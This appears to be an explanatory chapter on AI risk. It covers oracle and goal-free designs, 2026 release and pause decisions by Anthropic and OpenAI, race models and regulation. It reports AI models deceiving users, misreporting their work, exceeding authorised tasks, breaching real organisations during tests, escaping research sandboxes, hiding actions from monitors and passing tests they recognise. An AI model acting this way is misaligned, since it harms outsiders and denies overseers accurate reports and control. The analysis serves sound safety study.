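Some researchers would limit a system by its design instead of relying on an operator to restrict it. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the best-known proposal, an "oracle" that does nothing in the world except answer questions. The reasoning, as Oberman summarises it, is that even a misaligned system cannot act against people if it cannot act at all.

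Researchers noticed from the start that an oracle can cause harm through the people who act on its answers. If an engineer asks an oracle for a program to control a dam and installs it without understanding it, a hidden fault does the same damage as if the oracle had installed the program itself. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but could still be dangerous.

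How much safer it is to use a system that only answers questions depends on what people ask it. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, however clever its author. Nobody can check a thirty-year economic plan that way, so people would have to trust the system. They could also come to rely on it too heavily, even if every answer were honest.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI could reach superhuman ability in every field without any one system having broad, long-term goals. Separate services would each do a limited task with limited time and resources. For a bridge, one service might draw up designs, a second look for weaknesses and a third estimate the cost. People would then choose what to do next. Services could even develop new AI systems.

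A service that stops when its task is done has little use for extra power, so Drexler's design weakens the argument from instrumental convergence. The danger may return if somebody connects the services, because a program that feeds each result into the next service without human approval could behave much like a single agent.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system with no goals for what happens in the world. One part would develop theories to explain what it observes, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Besides helping scientists, the system could estimate how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm and block it if the probability is too high.

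Suppose the guard gives 90 per cent probability to a theory on which an action is harmless and 10 per cent to one on which it has a 50 per cent chance of poisoning a river. The estimated risk is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the guard blocks the action, whereas a system that used only the most probable theory would allow it. The guard would still need a definition of harm, which raises the difficulties with baselines that Richens and colleagues found. Scientist AI is a research programme, and nobody has built a superintelligent version to test.

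The main practical objection is that users want systems that act. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete systems that only advise, because they do not have to wait for people and can learn by choosing what to try. Turning a predictor into an agent is also simple in principle. A short program can query the predictor for the action that would best achieve some goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. The combined system then has a goal, even though the predictor still has none.

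Recent products fit this objection. OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to do more complex tasks with less human involvement, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Anthropic observes that more capable models can usually work well with more autonomy, which gives users a reason to supervise them less. But the objection is weaker against a guard than against an oracle, because a guard works alongside agents and does not have to replace them.

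A system without goals can also be misused. Anderljung and Hazell mention that people can use drug-discovery algorithms to identify new toxins. A program that predicts how poisonous compounds are helps a chemist avoid the worst ones, but a poisoner can use the same predictions to choose them. These designs therefore reduce the danger of a system pursuing its own goals much more than they reduce the danger from its users.

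### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Several decisions in 2026 show how developers handle these choices. Each case happened only once, so nobody can observe the result of a different decision.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, although its own safety policy did not require this. It gave the model to about 50 organisations for defensive security work, in a programme called Project Glasswing, and added about 150 more in June. Willison (2026) agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

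CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. People have rated more than 33,000 of all these flaws critical or high in severity.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 published repairs, about 7 per cent of the flaws found. That percentage is rough, because the partners' figures come from only 33 reports and, as ETV Bharat notes, organisations sorted their findings differently. Still, it suggests repair was much slower than discovery. One security executive warned in June that vendors would issue repairs faster than companies could install them.

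The US government took part in some of Anthropic's decisions about access. In late June, Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that the company was restoring access for selected organisations after the government agreed. Since October, Anthropic and the government have jointly reviewed applicants for Specialised Access. By the end of November, verified security teams in the American public sector could use a newer model, Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

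A general release in April might have led to a wave of attacks on systems that nobody had yet repaired. It might also have helped thousands of organisations outside the programme find their own flaws sooner. To compare these effects, researchers would need to know how many flaws attackers would have found and used first, which they cannot work out from the number that defenders found.

Restricting one model gave defenders only a short head start. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Whether defenders gained a lasting advantage depends on how many repairs they complete before others release comparable models.

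### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI made a different choice in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. It released the model, but the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Ordinary users could therefore use the model for other work, but the public's safety depended more on refusals that a determined user might get around.

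OpenAI tightened the restrictions as its model improved. In one of the company's tests on flaws in web browser software, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that OpenAI responded with stricter default limits. The company concedes that these limits hamper some legitimate research and that the new model is less useful than the old one even for security work the company permits.

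Nobody can tell how many attacks such limits prevent. After a refusal, a would-be attacker may give up, switch to another model, or do the work by hand, and OpenAI would see the conversation end the same way in each case.

Between these two releases, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. The model had fallen short in internal tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and told users accurately what it had done. According to Mediafax, which cites Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, although it was less likely to avoid tasks.

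Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often omitted known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar problem. The results that thezvi quotes compare the new model only with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not establish that it is more candid than GPT-6.1 Astra.

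The decision kept a model with known faults away from the public and shows that a developer can still stop a release late, but it isn't evidence that users would have been harmed. If the faults were rare, the main effect may have been a delay of some weeks, but if agents would have exceeded their authority in thousands of companies, the delay may have prevented serious damage.

### Tests that reached real organisations

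Testing is also a form of deployment, because testers give a system tasks, tools and permissions. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during security tests that the testers had configured wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported the disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The incidents dated back to April, and harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

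In the release decisions, a company chose who could use a model and for what. Here nobody had chosen to let the models attack these organisations. The models' permissions differed from those the testers meant to give them, much as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents were able to reach Hugging Face. Deciding carefully which tools a model may use protects outsiders only if someone also checks that the computers enforce that decision.

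Anthropic halted cyber tests by outside groups and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both said it would make sense to pace development after several incidents in which test versions of their models reached other organisations' platforms.

If the testers had configured everything correctly, the three organisations would presumably have escaped harm. But Anthropic might have learned much later, perhaps from a customer, how its models behave when nothing confines them to a test. It also matters whether the models recognised that their targets were real. A model that mistook a real company for part of the exercise made an error that better information could correct. If it recognised the company as real and continued, correct settings would have contained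 it during that test without making it safe to release.

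## Why careful developers and governments still take risks

Anthropic's testers made a mistake, but people also switch off safeguards on purpose, without wanting anyone to get hurt. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

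More or better engineers might have helped, but the next team would have faced the same pressures. Individuals also mattered. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor. A more attentive driver might have saved the woman, but Uber had left its cars without a working emergency brake for when a driver looked away.

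The other historical example is the railways of 1914. On a prominent interpretation of the First World War, armies depended on interlocking train timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. A government that waited to see what its neighbour did risked its troops arriving too late. Even governments that wanted only to defend themselves therefore had a reason to mobilise early, which alarmed other governments.

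Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered. A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known case that they did in *War by Timetable* (1969). Marc Trachtenberg later argued in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* that the leaders understood what mobilisation would probably lead to and were not trapped by it. When the Kaiser wanted to send the army only against Russia, his chief of staff told him that nobody could change the plan. The general in charge of the railways later wrote a book to show that he could have changed it. People who believe that competition leaves them no choice may therefore be wrong.

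Governments face similar pressure over AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. If two governments hold this view, neither needs to adopt the weapons first as long as each can see what the other is doing, but otherwise each may build them in case the other already has.

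### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how such pressure can make developers accept a risk of disaster that none of them wants. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

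A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 0.595 and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Its rival then has a reason to do the same. Once both are at 0.9, each again wins half the time, but its expected payoff is only 0.45, so both are worse off than if they had kept complete safety.

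They keep cutting until a further cut no longer pays. Lowering s by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by x. The gain and the loss balance when:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. In the example it gives 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams the chance rises to 80 per cent, because each team would rarely win anyway and so has less to lose by taking risks. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to zero with two teams and to 60 per cent with five.

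More information can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. Teams take risks to catch up when they know they are weak, and to stay ahead when they know a rival is close.

Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

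The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do, that all teams have the same enmity and know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Most people who work for an AI company would presumably much rather see a rival succeed than die in a catastrophe, which implies low enmity. If e is 0.1 and µ is 1, the teams in the no-information case don't cut safety at all until there are more than ten of them. The model therefore supports only the claim that careful developers will take risks if they care enough about winning.

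### Whether rivals can hold each other back

Real companies can watch each other and adjust their pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Self-interested firms slow down without any law when this risk is high, and race when it is low. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable.

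*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives numbers for a simpler game with the same pattern. Two developers who both play safe earn 59 each on average. A developer who cuts corners against a safe rival earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster, and its rival earns only 5.4. If both cut corners, each earns 68 if it avoids disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) derives these ranges for developers that always play safe or always cut corners:

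| Chance that cutting corners ends in disaster | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 51.5% | Both cut corners |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Both cut corners, or both play safe |
| Above 92.1% | Both play safe |

At a risk of one in three, both developers would still cut corners, because each considers only the winnings it would lose in a disaster, not everyone else's losses. In the middle range of risk, a developer that trusts its rival to play safe has good reason to play safe too, so reassurance could change the outcome even if the payoffs stayed the same.

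Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors. In Armstrong's model, firms choose only once, so learning that a rival is close just adds pressure to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other, so openness allows each firm to see a rival breaking away and react before it builds a large lead. Secrecy about internal models therefore matters a great deal, because a company can keep a new model internal for months.

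*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares what one company can achieve alone with what a rule for everyone would achieve. In the model, three companies divide their computing power among customers, safety and research on more capable models. A company that speeds up gets all of the advantage over its rivals but counts only a third of the extra danger, because the other two share it.

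| | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% at that company, 35% at the others | 57% |
| A rule makes all three slow down | 0.06% | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves about 27 per cent of what the common rule does. The percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition to make the companies race at the speed he had assumed. If the risk starts at 25 per cent, the common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent.

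Gan also finds that companies would slow down voluntarily if they all published their research findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, some would publish late or withhold results, and foreign rivals could use whatever the others published.

### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can also take too much risk when they are not competing. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people want only what is best for everyone, and any one of them can take a step that affects all the others. If each relies on their own judgement, the step happens whenever the most optimistic of them thinks it is a good idea, and that person is often mistaken.

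Suppose 20 developers each have an equally dangerous model that they should not release. Each judges its model independently and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe. The chance that at least one developer releases its model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, and a single release is enough to endanger the public.

Developers who use the same tests and read the same research tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were perfectly correlated, all 20 would be wrong at the same time, and the chance of a release would be only 5 per cent. In an intermediate case, a shared test has a 4 per cent chance of misleading everyone, and each developer has about a 1 per cent chance of making its own error when the test is right. Each is still wrong 5 per cent of the time, but the chance of at least one release is about 22 per cent.

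Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, for instance by majority vote. The chance that most of the 20 are wrong is below one in a billion if their errors are independent, but still 5 per cent if their errors are perfectly correlated, in which case a vote adds nothing. Correlation makes a dangerous release less likely, but it also makes agreement among developers much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

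Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If each of 20 developers had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a useful medical model, the chance that at least one blocked it would also be 64 per cent. A majority vote makes both errors less likely, but competing companies have little reason to accept its result.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that stops while its rivals continue may let a less careful one overtake it. But the pledge now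 no longer applies when the race is closest, which is when the leader in Armstrong and his co-authors' model takes the most risk.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety work would have time to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown. The essay and the letter don't change what a company gains by going faster, but the tools could make a binding limit possible. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics fear government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies.

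OpenAI has stopped training more than once. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused training again in September, after the agent in training contacted an outside chatbot, and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

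During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet, and the company fixed these before it resumed training. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore led to improvements, but OpenAI returned to the same competition afterwards.

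On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It said no incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the delay.

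Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and the company itself decides what counts as safety work.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or can check the new one. But it concedes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Its share price rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

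Amodei does not think voluntary restraint is enough. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes principles for a law covering frontier companies, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises. Under the law, regulators could block training, internal use or release when the risk was unacceptable. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency would also set capability levels that no company could exceed without matching safety improvements, though Amodei does not say what these levels should be.

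A law like this would change the incentive, because a company that slowed down would know that its American rivals had to do the same. Foreign companies could still continue. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Neither proposal had become law by early December.

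### The White House accord and binding laws

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Implementation has begun slowly. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027.

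The European Union, California, Illinois and New York have gone further and adopted binding rules for developers of the most capable models. The table compares the accord with three of these laws.

| Rules | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | None |
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
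| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, California's $1 million fine is about ten minutes' revenue. The European fine of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' revenue. California's fine is therefore unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain months on its rivals, though the duty to report incidents makes them harder to hide. The European rules are a stronger deterrent, partly because the European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

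None of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord could still reduce risk if the audits led companies to do more safety work. In Gan's model, raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 per cent at every company cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent. The chance would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing faster. The model doesn't test whether audits would lead to such an increase in safety work, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

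### Liability, reputation and treaties

Competition doesn't always make products dangerous, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Amodei wants any new law to leave that civil liability in place. After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with the victim's relatives and later sold its self-driving unit, though prosecutors charged only the driver.

Liability deters risk-taking less well when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can gain $20 billion by skipping a safety test, but doing so has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, which is less than it gains by skipping the test.

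Reputation can restrain companies before anyone is hurt. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers that divide a market according to their speed, where any developer caught taking unsafe shortcuts earns nothing in that round. If one of two competing companies doubles its speed by taking shortcuts, it gets two-thirds of the market instead of half, so shortcuts pay only if the chance of being caught is below 25 per cent. A large prize for winning the whole race would raise that threshold. Reputation also works only if customers can discover the shortcuts, and the public learned about Uber's emergency brake only after someone had died.

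Governments have restrained each other too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The missile treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Montreal Protocol is still in force, helped by substitutes for the banned chemicals and restrictions on trade with countries that did not join.

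Agreements to limit AI development can work only if governments agree on what to limit and can detect and punish violations. Satellites can find the large data centres that frontier training requires, just as they could find missile sites. But a satellite image doesn't show whether a data centre is serving customers or training a more powerful model, so governments would need inspections or monitoring equipment inside the building.

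## Whether the outcome really depends on human decisions

Treaties and inspections are worthwhile only if human decisions still affect how much harm AI does. When a system does not intend harm, decisions made before and during deployment almost certainly have some effect on the amount of harm. In Anthropic's cyber tests of Claude Opus 5.5, changing only the access terms changed how often the model succeeded.

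This does not imply that good decisions about deployment are enough to keep people safe, or that the system's design makes no difference. The invented figures below, for the chance of a serious accident in a year, are consistent with the original claim but not with either of these stronger ones.

| | Cautious deployment | Loose deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Well-designed system | 1% | 10% |
| Badly designed system | 4% | 40% |

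Deployment changes the risk tenfold here, but design also changes it fourfold, and even the best combination of the two leaves some risk. The modest claim also leaves open whose decisions count, and the people who bear the risk may have no say in either the design or the deployment.

### Whether technology is neutral

In Arab News in 2026, Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, made the common claim that technology is neutral in itself and that the people who invent, introduce and regulate it determine whether it does good or harm. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can be used to build a house or crush a skull.

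Few philosophers defend this view explicitly, as Heyndels (2023) points out in *Technology and Neutrality*. An exception is Pitt (2014), in *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*. On Heyndels's reconstruction, Pitt argues that no artefact embodies a moral value, because it could do so only if people could identify that value in it by observation, and they cannot. Heyndels rejects the claim that they cannot. A purely physical description of a city bench with spikes on it leaves out that somebody put the spikes there to stop homeless people from sleeping. Researchers can find out what an artefact is for, and through that, which values it serves.

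The best-known attack on the idea that technology is neutral is *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986). His most famous example is about 200 low bridges on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly built to keep buses, and the poor and black passengers who rode them, off his parkways. Later scholars disputed whether the story is accurate.

Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester is more useful here because nobody accused the machine's inventors of wanting to hurt anyone. The harvester cost more than $50,000 and cut harvesting costs by $5 to $7 a ton. If that saving does not already account for the purchase price, a grower saving $6 a ton has to harvest about 8,300 tons to recover $50,000. That would take under two years for a farm producing 5,000 tons a year, but nearly seventeen for one producing 500. The number of tomato growers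 in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. A small grower could not have avoided these losses by using the harvester more responsibly.

Winner concludes that people choose both whether to adopt a technology and which design to adopt. They have by far the most freedom when they first introduce it, because investment and habit soon make the choice hard to change. The managers of a hospital that has let most of its pharmacists go still make decisions about their AI system, but that earlier decision has made most of the alternatives very expensive.

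He also considers a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular form of authority. The atom bomb needs a strict chain of command under any kind of government, whereas solar power may suit local control without requiring it. Superintelligence could resemble the bomb. If anyone with access could cause a catastrophe, people would have a strong reason to limit access to a few, who could then dominate everyone else. Superintelligence would not require such an arrangement if safeguards could make wide access safe, but nobody knows whether they could.

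Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, criticize philosophers for concentrating on single artefacts and their immediate effects. They want to ask how technologies help make politics possible. That question fits the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI changes people's ability to make collective decisions.

People who rely on the hopeful argument have another reason to drop the hammer comparison. Premise 1 is about the system's intentions, and a hammer has none. If a system has aims, or behaves as if it does, the developer who trained it has already determined part of what it will do when other people use it.

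### The argument that no deployment would be safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that careful deployment could not make a superintelligence safe. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them on data and cannot read a system's aims from the resulting weights.
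2. Training selects for behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour, so the system will probably end up with aims that nobody chose.
3. A superintelligence with such aims would have other uses for the resources people need, and would be able to take them.
4. The first serious failure would kill everyone, so developers could not learn from it.
5. So nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

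They illustrate the second step with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

This is an argument against premise 1 of the hopeful argument, at least in the stronger form that requires intent alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the system to be indifferent to people rather than hateful, and to get rid of anyone who might switch it off or build a rival. They conclude that developers could not know that they had built a system with good intentions, and probably would not have built one. The argument does not show that a well-intentioned system would be dangerous, because by Ward and colleagues' test, the system it describes would intend the harm as a means.

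If they are right, decisions about access, permissions and supervision would come too late, because the system could get around all of them. People would still have decided the outcome when they chose to build the system, and that choice would matter more than any other.

The outcome depends heavily on how well tests distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones. Suppose developers think their system has a 50 per cent chance of having safe aims, and a safe system always passes their tests. If an unsafe one passes only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the system is safe to about 91 per cent. If an unsafe system recognises the tests and passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises it only to about 53 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be at least as hard to test as the system in the second case.

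The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less worried. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call deception an engineering problem and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deceit. They also argue that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips steals them because that is faster, its owner will switch it off long before anyone lets it run a factory. This argument is good for systems that fail early and visibly, but weaker for one that behaves well until it has power. The record of 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's first review of Claude Mythos Preview missed important problems, but the company found them later, and the mistake was not catastrophic.

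### Proposals to ban superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the magazine Persuasion (2026) that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban. He sees no prospect of a technical method that would keep people in control. Even if one scientist found such a method, he adds, another company or country could go ahead without it.

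Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban because the supply chain is narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. The data centres use as much power as small cities, and the Federation of American Scientists has mapped the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates from freely available satellite images. Countries in the agreement could respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence.

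He expects this advantage to shrink. Suppose training a superintelligence takes 100,000 chips this year, and better methods cut the number by two-thirds every year. After five years, about 400 chips would be enough, and inspectors would probably be unable to find every building that held them. A ban might therefore need to limit research or chip sales as well as large data centres, which would make it more intrusive.

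Miotti compares his proposal to nuclear non-proliferation and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison gives limited support, because several more countries acquired the bomb in that time, while a ban on superintelligence would have to stop even the first one from being built. The ban would also need a clear threshold, which is hard to set because developers do not know in advance exactly what a larger training run will produce.

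A reply, also published in Persuasion, accepts that governments should test and approve the most powerful systems but rejects a ban. It argues that the same AI that could design a deadly virus might produce a vaccine against all such viruses, and that advanced AI might also help with asteroids, climate change or failing power grids. It also argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, so predicting that machines will exceed ours makes little sense. According to the reply, software that improves software is not new, and most such processes eventually level off.

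The point about benefits is the strongest of these. A ban lasting decades could lead to many deaths if certain cures required a superintelligence. But Miotti wants to prohibit only superintelligence, and weaker systems might find many of the same cures. The other points are less persuasive. A system could be better than people at hacking or planning even if its intelligence cannot be measured, and progress could level off well above the human level. The reply also claims that users can now inspect a chatbot's deliberations by reading its displayed reasoning, but models can sometimes evade monitors that read it.

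Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. On that view, campaigners have to produce evidence that would persuade people outside their camp. The principle is hard to apply if waiting for such evidence might be fatal, and the two sides disagree about whether it might be.

### A superintelligent guardian

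Other people hope that a superintelligence could make some of the decisions. Most of the harms described in the earlier sections would come from people attacking each other, competing, or retraining systems for their own ends. A system that protected people from one another might prevent those harms.

The least ambitious way for an AI to protect people is to refuse to take part in harmful acts. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself makes the request. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight of AI, so Claude may object to an order but should not deceive or sabotage the people who supervise it. Such refusals to help seize power would restore some of the protection against coups that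 is lost when machines replace soldiers. However, Anthropic could rewrite the document and retrain the model, and one model's refusals do not stop anybody from using another.

A more ambitious guardian would serve everyone's interests rather than its operator's. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a version called "coherent extrapolated volition". The system would try to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and would act where those wishes agreed. Where they do not agree, someone has to supply a rule, and two guardians that could both claim to serve everyone may act differently. Suppose a dam would benefit nine villagers by 2 each, but a tenth would lose her home, which counts as a loss of 10. A guardian that adds up gains and losses builds the dam, because the total is 18 − 10 = 8, but one that requires everyone's consent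 does not.

The most ambitious proposal is a single authority for the whole world, which Bostrom calls a singleton. It could be a democratic world government, a tyranny or an AI. It could end the competition that leads careful developers to take risks. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny" with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance, to delay more dangerous technologies until people knew how to make them safe. But a singleton strong enough to prevent every threat to its rule could also prevent people from correcting it. Bostrom counts a stable, repressive world regime as an existential risk.

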